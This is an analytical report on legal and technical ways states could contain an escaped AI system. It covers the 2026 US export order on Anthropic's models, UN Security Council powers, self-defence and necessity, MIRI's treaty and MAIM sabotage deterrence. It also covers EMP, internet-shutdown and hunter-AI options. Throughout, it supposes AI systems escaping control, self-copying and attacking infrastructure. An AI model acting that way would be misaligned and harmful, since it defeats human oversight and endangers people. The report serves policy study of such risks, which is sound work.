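The US government has shown that it can act quickly without a law designed for the purpose. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it supplied its Mythos or Fable models to any destination abroad, or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

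Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The export order led to a worldwide shutdown because of how Anthropic managed its accounts.

The government was worried about misuse rather than loss of control. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the method used to find only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

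The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is an export regulation from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The government regularly sends such "is informed" letters about chips and usually keeps them private, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

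Both grounds are open to challenge. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests the existing law may not cover it. The regulation also concerns military intelligence agencies in certain countries, whereas the order applied to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for such a broad requirement.

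The procedure also drew objections. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on June 18, four members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, and what evidence would persuade it to lift the order. According to S&P Global, the head of the bureau told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already sued to overturn the order.

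The government relaxed the order on June 26 for some trusted partners and withdrew it on June 30, after 18 days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls.

The order worked as an emergency measure in that both models were soon unavailable. But Anthropic cooperated, and it could have kept both models running for Americans if it had been able to check every user's nationality. The order would have been much less useful against a rogue AI, because an agent that had escaped its controls wouldn't need a customer account. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would provide emergency orders better suited to that case.

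European lawmakers quoted by Sobhan described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. If other countries see American emergency powers mainly as a threat to their access to AI, they may be less willing to agree to joint ones.

### Chinese emergency law

Chinese authorities have the broadest powers of the three. Under the Emergency Response Law, local governments dealing with accidents can restrict the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that might worsen the harm. For public security incidents, the authorities can also take control of facilities and electricity supplies in a particular area. The Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a given area, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet.

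An official could apply these powers directly to a data centre, whether or not the company had put a model on the market or exported it. The main uncertainty is how the authorities would classify an AI emergency, because the Emergency Response Law has separate rules for natural disasters, accidents, public health and public security. They would probably find a category, since the national plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes.

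Rules specific to AI are less developed. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI Safety Governance Framework, which names loss of human control as a risk, as non-binding guidance. The 2025 emergency guidelines for generative AI are also practice guidance and create no new powers to compel compliance. In an AI emergency, officials would have to rely on general laws, which give them plenty of discretion but were probably drafted without such a case in mind.

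### Giving the same order in three places

Suppose A is the United States, B is Ireland and C is China, and all three agree to disconnect the system's data centres for 48 hours. China could probably order this under its existing laws. In Ireland, the European Commission could tell the model's provider to withdraw it from the market, but forcing the data centre's owner to disconnect it would require a separate legal power. American officials could ask the operator to cooperate, or use export rules and hope the company responded as Anthropic did.

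The simplest remedy would be a treaty that required all parties to pass the same short law. That law would require an operator to disconnect a listed data centre within an hour of receiving a valid order. The operator could challenge the order in court only after complying, and would receive compensation if the alarm proved false. Governments could legislate before the treaty entered into force. Australia passed its chemical weapons law in February 1994, more than three years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

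## Legal authority without consent: the Security Council, necessity and force

Identical laws in every country help only if each government is willing and able to use them. Suppose the system is running in a data centre in B, and B's government refuses to disconnect it because it thinks A is exaggerating. Or suppose B is in a civil war, and rebels hold the area around the data centre. In both cases, A needs an order from the UN Security Council or a legal argument for acting alone.

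Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Bombing a data centre in B or sending soldiers to cut its cables would clearly break this rule.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify. Many governments compare their effects with those of ordinary weapons. On that view, an attack that blew up a power station would count as force, but one that disconnected a data centre for two days probably wouldn't. Governments disagree about whether it could still violate B's sovereignty. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no specific rule of sovereignty against cyber operations, whereas France said in 2019 that just breaking into French systems could violate France's sovereignty. If Britain is right, A might be able to disconnect the data centre remotely without breaking international law.

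### What the Security Council can order

Chapter VII of the Charter gives the Council much stronger powers than any AI body has proposed for itself:

1. Under Article 39, the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It has to do this before it can adopt enforcement measures, as the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace* explains.
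2. Under Article 40, it can call for provisional measures that don't affect anyone's legal claims. It could ask B to isolate the data centre for 48 hours, and B could agree without admitting that anything was wrong.
3. Under Article 41, it can order measures short of armed force, such as sanctions. The list includes the "complete or partial interruption" of postal, telegraphic, radio "and other means of communication", which would cover internet cables.
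4. Under Article 42, it can use force if it considers that the milder measures have failed or would fail.

UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. B couldn't object that its data centres were a domestic matter, because the Charter's protection for such matters does not apply to enforcement under Chapter VII.

The Council has no engineers or soldiers of its own. The Charter's drafters expected states to set forces aside for it, but states never made the agreements to do so, so in practice the Council authorises willing governments to act. It could also order B's neighbours to cut the cables at their end without B's help. But the system would keep running inside B, and people there would lose their internet connections to other countries.

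### Whether a rogue AI could threaten the peace

The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and the Council has interpreted the phrase broadly.

| Resolution | Threat | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| 1373 (2001) | International terrorism | Ordered all states to criminalise terrorist financing and freeze terrorists' assets |
| 1540 (2004) | Spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Ordered all states to pass laws to keep these weapons from non-state groups |
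| 2177 (2014) | The Ebola outbreak in Africa | Called for aid and an end to travel restrictions, without binding enforcement measures |

The Council's response to Ebola is the closest precedent for an accidental loss of control, because the outbreak was not an attack. If an escaped AI system were disabling hospitals in several countries, the Council could fairly easily find a threat to the peace. The case would be harder if the system had harmed nobody, though resolution 1540 also addressed a mostly future danger.

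Using resolution 1540 as a model, the Council could order every state, before any emergency, to pass a law requiring data centre operators to obey a valid disconnection order. This would bind even governments that would never join an AI treaty. Some governments objected to resolution 1540 because it let 15 states legislate for the whole world, and they would probably object to an AI version too. Many countries were also slow to pass the laws that resolution 1540 required.

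So far the Council has only discussed AI. At its first formal meeting on the subject, in July 2023, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned of a risk of human extinction (United Nations, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*). In December 2024, Russia warned against Western-led rules (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*).

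The September 2026 meeting came closest to discussing containment. Yoshua Bengio told members that they faced a threat "that none can contain alone", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the Council should share good practice and not set up "a global regulatory scheme".

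The Council returned to AI on November 24. Secretary-General António Guterres named military use, disinformation and an uncontrolled race between companies and countries as three main risks to peace, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. He did not include an escaped system among them. India's ambassador raised misuse by terrorists, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). The Council's terrorism resolutions already provide a model for addressing that risk. We found no resolution determining that AI threatens the peace.

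### The veto

A Chapter VII decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can block it by voting against it. A party to a dispute must abstain from Council decisions on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI, but not from decisions on enforcement. The United States could therefore veto an order to disconnect a data centre in Virginia, and China could do the same for one in Guizhou.

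This is a serious weakness because the most capable systems come mainly from these two countries. The Council is more likely to be useful once a system has spread to a third country that no permanent member wants to protect.

The Security Council can act quickly. Every member must keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, and when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council demanded its withdrawal the same day. If a permanent member vetoes a resolution, the General Assembly can take up the matter and recommend action, but it can't order B to disconnect anything.

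### Acting without the Council

If the Council is deadlocked, A has three main arguments left. The table assumes that A can meet the conditions for each.

| Argument | What A has to show | Could it justify bombing? | Could it justify remote disconnection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An armed attack, and no peaceful way to stop it | Yes | Yes |
| Countermeasures | B has broken an obligation it owes to A | No | Probably |
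| Necessity | Grave and imminent peril, and no other way out | Very probably not | Possibly |

### Self-defence when nobody ordered the attack

Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The defending state must immediately report its actions to the Council. Under customary law, its response must also be necessary and proportionate.

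A's first difficulty would be showing that there had been an armed attack. The deadly attack on Los Angeles in RAND's exercise might well qualify, but the break-in at Hugging Face would not.

Lawyers also disagree about who can commit an armed attack. In a 2004 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice described the right of self-defence as applying when one state attacks another. The United States and many other governments think it also covers attacks by independent groups, and can cite the Council's mention of self-defence the day after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2005, the Court declined to decide whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could trigger that right.

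That debate is about groups of people. If no person directed the AI system, lawyers could compare its behaviour to an accident, such as a dam bursting upstream, which gives nobody a right of self-defence. They could also argue that Article 51 doesn't specify who the attacker must be, and that people in A need protection whoever or whatever is attacking them. No state appears to have tested either argument.

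Even if an attack occurred, A has to justify acting in B, which didn't carry it out. Supporters of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine say A may act if B won't or can't stop the attack from its territory. The United States relied on this doctrine in September 2014 to justify air strikes against Islamic State in Syria, and Turkey, Australia and Canada have made similar arguments. Under most versions, A must first ask B to act, unless asking would be pointless or give the attacker time to escape.

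Critics, including Mexico and Brazil, argue that the Charter contains no such exception and that the doctrine lets A judge its own case. AI would make this problem worse. A might call B "unwilling" if B's experts examined the logs and honestly concluded that the system was harmless, or "unable" if B offered to disconnect the data centre in three days, after moving a hospital to another service.

Timing is a further obstacle, because many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might develop later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the Council unanimously condemned the strike. A system that is copying itself but has hurt nobody is closer to that reactor than to an army about to invade, so A would have a weak case for bombing its data centre.

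### Countermeasures and the duty to prevent harm

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use to make another state stop breaking international law. For example, state A might suspend a trade agreement with state B or break into B's network to isolate a data centre. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. State A must normally ask B to comply first, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measure must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and it must not involve force.

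Isolating a data centre meets these conditions fairly well because engineers can reconnect it later, but destroying its chips does not. Most lawyers also think only the injured state can take countermeasures. Estonia has argued since 2019 that other states may use them to help the victim of a cyberattack, but France has rejected this. If a small country lacked the skills to isolate a foreign data centre, an ally might therefore be unable to do it legally on its behalf.

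The main difficulty is identifying the obligation that B has broken. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The Court ruled that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Once A had sent B convincing evidence, B would know about the system and would probably have to make reasonable efforts to stop it. But some governments doubt that this duty is binding for computer networks. And if B tried its best and failed, as it might during a civil war, it would have broken no obligation, so A could not use countermeasures against it.

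*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a broader duty under international law to regulate AI's extinction risk, even though no treaty addresses it. The paper accepts that nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction. It relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when harm could be serious and irreversible. The paper bases the duty to regulate on two claims: that this is a general principle of international law, and that it guides how states must fulfil their duty under human rights law to protect life.

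The argument has some support in recent law. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice advised that states must exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. It would be odd if this kind of duty covered gradual warming but not a sudden catastrophe.

However, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, lawyers still debate the precise legal content of the precautionary principle, and many deny that it binds states outside particular treaties. The principle can also be used to argue against emergency action, since shutting down an AI service may endanger patients who rely on it and intervening abroad may start a war.

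The human rights part of the argument also has gaps. A state's duties under the right to life mainly cover people under its own jurisdiction, and whether B has such duties to people in A is contested. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights. The United States has ratified it but denies that the treaty applies abroad.

The duty is therefore probably too uncertain for A to rely on in an emergency. It's still a useful argument for domestic regulation, and if courts came to accept it, A could more easily show that B had broken the law. Even then, A could respond with countermeasures but not with military force.

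### Necessity

A state can plead necessity even if the state it acts against has done nothing wrong. Under Article 25 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), breaking an obligation must have been the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act must also not seriously harm an essential interest of the state owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

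Suppose A secretly disconnects the data centre in B for 48 hours. If B's government was still considering the evidence, or if the developer could have stopped the system from its own headquarters, disconnection wasn't the only way to avert the danger. The International Court of Justice applied the test strictly in 1997, when Hungary tried to excuse abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube. The Court found that the environmental dangers were too uncertain and not imminent, and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them. A would face the same objection about uncertainty if experts disagreed about what the system was about to do.

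A state also can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, which could exclude the countries most likely to want to use the plea. If an American company had built the system and American regulators had failed to supervise it, B could argue that the United States had helped create the emergency. The contribution has to be substantial, so a government that had supervised the company properly might still succeed.

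Necessity very probably can't excuse bombing, because it never excuses breaking the most fundamental rules of international law, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them. A minority argue that small uses of force fall outside that ban. Even if a plea of necessity succeeds, the state that acted may have to compensate the other state for the damage.

### The *Torrey Canyon*

The best-known example of necessity is the case of the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran aground on March 18, 1967, on the Seven Stones reef, between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End. It was carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. The ship was registered in Liberia and lay outside British territorial waters, so Britain had no ordinary right to destroy it.

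Salvage crews tried to pull the tanker off the rocks, but it broke apart and oil drifted towards the beaches of Cornwall. On March 28, ten days after the grounding, British aircraft began bombing the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal justification, though it emphasised the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. No government protested. The International Law Commission later cited the episode in its commentary on necessity.

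States then wrote rules for the next such case. The *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1969), as published by PacLII, allows a coastal state to act on the high seas against "grave and imminent danger" from oil pollution after a shipping accident. Most of the convention's conditions have a natural equivalent for AI.

| 1969 Convention | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|
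| Consult the state where the ship is registered and other affected states first, except in extreme urgency | Telephone B's duty officer first, unless copies are already leaving |
| Choose independent experts from a standing list, if there is time to consult them | Keep engineers from several countries on call |
| Avoid risk to human life as far as possible | Move hospitals to a backup before disconnecting them |
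| Stop as soon as the danger has passed | Reconnect the data centre once tests show that the system is gone |
| Pay for damage caused by going further than reasonably necessary | Compensate the operator for an excessive shutdown |
| Settle disputes by conciliation, then arbitration | Do the same after the emergency |

To judge proportionality, a coastal state has to consider how large and how probable the damage is, how likely its measures are to work, and what damage they would do. Invented figures give a rough idea of how this might apply to AI. If there is a 10% chance that a system will do $100 billion of damage, and isolating one data centre has a 60% chance of preventing it, isolation prevents $6 billion of damage on average. This would easily justify a shutdown that cost $500 million. If copies have already spread and isolating that data centre has only a 1% chance of success, it prevents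 only $100 million of damage on average, and the same shutdown is disproportionate even though the threat is just as serious.

The comparison is seriously limited because the Convention applies on the high seas, where no state is sovereign, whereas almost all data centres are on some state's territory. A treaty that let A act inside B without asking would be a much bigger concession, and B would have to consent to it in advance. The Convention also excludes warships and other ships on non-commercial government service, and governments would surely want the same exception for military data centres.

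Timing is another concern, because the Convention didn't enter into force until May 1975, more than eight years after the wreck, even though states had adopted it in less than three. IMO's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, a summary by the UN's shipping agency, describes a 1973 protocol that extended the rules to a list of other hazardous substances, which states have since updated. An AI treaty could list the systems it covers in a similar way, so that governments could update the list instead of negotiating a new treaty for each new technology.

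### Rules for countries that have not joined

Some of the draft treaties include measures to control states that never accepted them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, would offer security and access to AI infrastructure to states that joined. Members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that refused, and could impose sanctions on them.

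Members could also use the draft's "Protective Actions" (sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes) against a non-member if credible evidence showed that it was developing superintelligence or about to start. Except in an emergency, a member would first have to try other approaches, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The member would publish a statement of its aims, limit harm to civilians where practical and stop once the threat had ended. The draft forbids permanent occupation and the use of a strike as a pretext for regime change.

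MIRI's draft treaty relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter and claims that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. This is a weak legal basis. The Charter overrides any conflicting treaty, so the treaty's members can't give one another permission to bomb a state outside it. Members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but an outside state has made no such promise. If a member bombed it, it could claim self-defence and call on its allies for help.

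The MIRI team cites as precedents UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, which the United States and Israel reportedly carried out, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that states sometimes act this way, but only the sanctions had the Security Council's authority. The team argues that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty allows, and that explicit rules deter violations and limit abuse. This political argument is reasonable, and the limits on Protective Actions are better than none, but the argument doesn't make the strikes lawful.

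The trigger could also be very broad. Under the earlier version of the treaty, in *If Anyone Builds It*, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^24 operations without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The MIRI team estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations to train. A non-member country that trained a similar model for its schools could in theory face military action.

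Under the earlier version, a departing member must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. *If Anyone Builds It* presents the text as an illustration by people who are "not well-versed in international law".

Despite its breadth, the clause might not cover an emergency like the one in the example. It applies to activities "aimed at" developing or deploying superintelligence. If a rogue system had copied itself to a data centre in B without B's knowledge, B would have had no such aim, and the system might be far from superintelligent.

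A better version would require members to go to the Security Council first whenever there was time. MIRI's plan already assumes that the United States and China agree, which would remove the two most likely vetoes. They would then need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. That would still be difficult, but the Council, unlike the coalition, could lawfully authorise force against a state that had never joined the agreement.

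## What one state could do alone

If the Security Council is deadlocked and B still refuses to disconnect its data centre, A has to act alone. It can switch off the copies of the system on its own territory without anyone's permission. It can also sabotage or bomb the machines in B. If copies have reached unknown computers around the world, it could attack infrastructure that every country depends on, such as the internet. Each of these steps would do more harm to other countries than the last and carry a greater risk of war.

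### Switching off machines at home

A shutdown at home solves the problem only if the system runs nowhere else. If country A stops three-quarters of the copies, and the rest double every day and find enough chips in countries B and C, the system will be back to its old size in two days. A country with a large share of the world's AI chips would do better, because the surviving copies might not find enough chips elsewhere to regrow.

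A state could also cut itself off from the global internet. In a November 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer suggests that the United States might isolate itself if it could make every American backbone company stop announcing its routes to other networks. It would then be harder for copies of the AI system abroad to attack American hospitals. Copies inside the country would keep running, though, and American companies would lose contact with their customers and offices abroad.

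Many leading American AI companies use foreign subsidiaries and contractors, and Barnett and Scher ask whether this could hinder a government trying to shut down dangerous work.

Barnett and Scher also consider a broader step, in which the United States stops its companies' most dangerous AI work before any other country agrees to do the same. This would allow time for negotiations if the American lead was large enough. It would also show other governments that Washington was serious, because a government only pretending to be alarmed would be unlikely to make that sacrifice. But they doubt the arrangement would be stable for long, since other countries would eventually catch up. If the lead was small, China would have to stop too. The MIRI team estimates a six-month lead, which would leave time to negotiate emergency measures but probably not a full treaty.

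### Sabotaging another state's machines

A government could interfere with a foreign AI project in many ways. Barnett and Scher mention poisoning training data on the internet, disrupting a data centre's power supply, interfering with chip production and, at the extreme, bombing data centres. States have used similar methods against weapons programmes. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear project, for example, and the United States used cyberattacks against North Korea's.

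Some of these methods would be useless in an emergency. Poisoned data affects only models still in training, and a shortage of new chips takes months to have an effect. A would need to destroy the data centre in B or cut its power or connections, and a cyberattack would probably require access that A had gained beforehand. Even a fully successful attack would stop only the copies at that site.

The best-known proposal for using sabotage would apply before an emergency. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,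 or MAIM.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning and answers critics. A state with sole access to superintelligence might develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and the rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to use them. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most plausible route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. The developer could also lose control of the resulting systems, which would threaten its allies as well as its enemies.

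Either prospect gives other states a motive for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think those states also have the means, because the most advanced projects depend on fragile supply chains and on huge data centres that are hard to put underground. In September 2025, they described security at most AI companies as remarkably lax.

MAIM is meant to make this threat more orderly. States would tell each other which activities they would not tolerate, starting with a recursion. If a rival went ahead anyway, they would start with mild sabotage and warn that worse would follow. They would avoid protecting their own data centres so heavily that rivals took it for a bid for dominance, and would negotiate ways to check on each other. The simplest version needs no new treaty.

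The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, under which each side threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that because sabotage under MAIM comes first and disables the project, it can work even if the victim never learns who did it.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival. A state that gives in to the threat loses about as much as it would if others sabotaged its programme, so it may as well keep going. Suppose the programme is worth 10 points if it succeeds and nothing if the state loses it. If the probability of successful sabotage is p, racing ahead is worth 10(1 − p) points on average, which is better than giving in unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

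Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push a state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. Suppose a slower project, without a recursion, is worth 4 points if rivals leave it alone. Racing is then the worse choice if p exceeds 60%. If the state expects a 50% chance that rivals will wreck the slower project too, that project is worth only 2 points, and p has to exceed 80% for racing to be the worse choice. On these invented figures, the threat discourages racing most when everyone knows which projects are allowed.

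Critics think MAIM's red lines are too unclear for that, or would come too late. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it takes months to years, and that better monitoring would let states set earlier red lines.

They also think a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The argument is fair for an act that everyone recognises as hostile, but companies train AI models every day, so a vague line on training would leave much more room for misunderstanding.

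Rivals also have to find a project before they can sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, warns that poor visibility and sudden advances could catch states off guard. Barnett and Scher compare the time rivals need with "breakout time", the time a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If breakout takes six weeks, but a rival needs four weeks to detect it and three more to prepare an attack, the attack comes a week too late. A project that needed only a little more training of an existing model would be especially hard to catch.

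Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the size of the data centres. That is reasonable for the largest projects, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 chips or more.

States could reduce this problem by letting rivals see more of their AI development, much as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights. They could also lengthen breakout times by dismantling some data centres, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required countries to scrap ships. Barnett and Scher point out that, with such changes, MAIM would resemble their Off Switch proposal. It would also require considerable agreement between rivals.

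According to Barnett and Scher, MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but open enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage. A weakness that lets a foreign agency into a data centre could also let a rogue AI out. Sabotage might also stop working over time, as each side used up its methods and repaired the weaknesses that earlier attacks had exposed.

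Sabotage could also start a war. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers have sometimes launched preventive wars against threats of this kind. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The post concludes that MAIM makes miscalculation more likely.

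Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence, but that would be a weak legal argument for striking a system that had not yet hurt anyone.

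"Superintelligence Strategy" is probably right that governments will prepare for sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. But this doesn't show that MAIM would make war less likely. The paper's argument for that relies on discussions of red lines, known steps of escalation and verification, which all require rivals to communicate. Barnett and Scher add that even if MAIM kept the peace, states might still rush to build a dangerous system for economic reasons and lose control of it.

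### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

Sabotaging a few known data centres would do little against a system with copies all over the world. Vermeer's paper examines three responses to such a system: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. He chose them because they could have worldwide effects and the United States might be able to carry them out alone at short notice. He left out bombing power or computing infrastructure, or attacking it with high-powered microwaves, because these would be hard to do globally.

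A nuclear warhead exploding high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse. The first part of the pulse is very brief and creates high voltages in wires and circuits below. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, it would produce about 500 volts in a piece of metal one centimetre long, which could permanently damage small electronic components. Longer cables would pick up higher voltages. A slower part of the pulse can damage power grids.

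A single explosion affects a large area, but most of it only weakly. A bigger warhead hardly helps, because the strength of the pulse levels off. A higher explosion spreads the pulse more widely but weakens it. An explosion below 100 kilometres could affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them, roughly the area of Iceland, would receive more than 75% of the peak strength.

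Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. At 100,000 square kilometres per explosion, covering a tenth of the Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take 150. The state would also have to stagger them, because each explosion disturbs the part of the atmosphere that helps produce the pulse, and the length of the gaps is unknown.

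The option makes sense only under four assumptions:

1. **The pulse would damage enough electronics.** A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, so the same piece of metal inside would pick up about 50 volts. Large data centres may have similar protection, and the only way to find out what would survive is to set off a real pulse.
2. **The United States would have enough suitable warheads and missiles.** Vermeer assumes it could reach a limited set of targets, such as one country's data centres, but worldwide coverage could take hundreds of explosions.
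3. **The attack would harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight back.** If the system had backups or shielded robots, people might destroy the computers and communications they needed for the next stage of the emergency.
4. **Other nuclear powers would not retaliate.** The United States would be using nuclear weapons to cripple their infrastructure.

The pulse might damage power grids even if it left many computers working, so homes could lose electricity while data centres ran on backup power.

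The fourth assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. Officials in Moscow or Beijing would detect American nuclear missiles and then lose power and communications, much as they would expect at the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer writes that, without communication between governments and a credible signal of intent, the operation would look exactly like a pre-emptive strike. Even partner countries might respond with nuclear weapons. A telephone call beforehand to explain about a rogue AI might not be enough, because a government planning a real first strike could give the same explanation. Staggering the explosions would increase the danger, since nobody outside Washington would know where the next one would be.

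Vermeer chose this option partly because it needs no one else's agreement, but it would be safe only if other nuclear powers believed an American explanation within minutes. He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. If officials know where the machines are, he prefers cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region.

### Shutting down the internet

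A state could try to shut down the internet to stop copies of an AI system from spreading and working together. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 networks that carry one another's traffic, and its designers built it to keep working when some networks fail. Vermeer considers three ways to disrupt it.

| What the United States would disrupt | Likely effect | Why it might not stop the system |
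|---|---|---|
| Routing, through which networks tell each other what addresses they can reach | Most of the internet would become unreachable if all the largest backbone companies withdrew their routes | Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, automatic systems might reverse the change, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks |
| The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | Most lookups would probably fail after a day | Many networks keep copies of the directory, and software can use numerical addresses directly |
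| Exchange points and undersea cables | International traffic would slow down, and some regions might lose contact | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private lines |

The directory may be the most practical target for the United States. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are headquartered there. The other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But names exist mainly because people find them easier to use than numbers, and an AI system could manage without them.

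Disconnecting the physical infrastructure would be more robust, but it would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Almost every country would have to agree, so one state could hardly do it alone. Some traffic would probably still get through.

A partial shutdown could slow the spread of copies more than it hinders their cooperation, because a slow connection delays a large file of weights far more than a short instruction. Copies already in place could therefore keep working together.

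An internet shutdown would disrupt banks, industrial control systems, traffic control, emergency services and armed forces, which all depend on the internet for some of their work. Vermeer expects a shutdown without preparation to cause massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being, depending on which services failed and for how long.

The system would also still exist during an internet shutdown, so responders would have to remove its copies separately, without using the internet to organise the work. Responders to the Conficker worm organised through a mailing list, which would have been useless in such a shutdown.

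### Releasing one AI to fight another

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools, and he describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the computers the rogue AI was using and keep the processors busy with useless calculations. A "hunter/killer AI" would spread in a similar way but look for the rogue system and delete it.

Both would have to break into computers and stay there. Vermeer assumes this would be feasible by then, because the rogue AI would presumably already be able to do it. The vermin would also have to rewrite themselves quickly enough to avoid removal.

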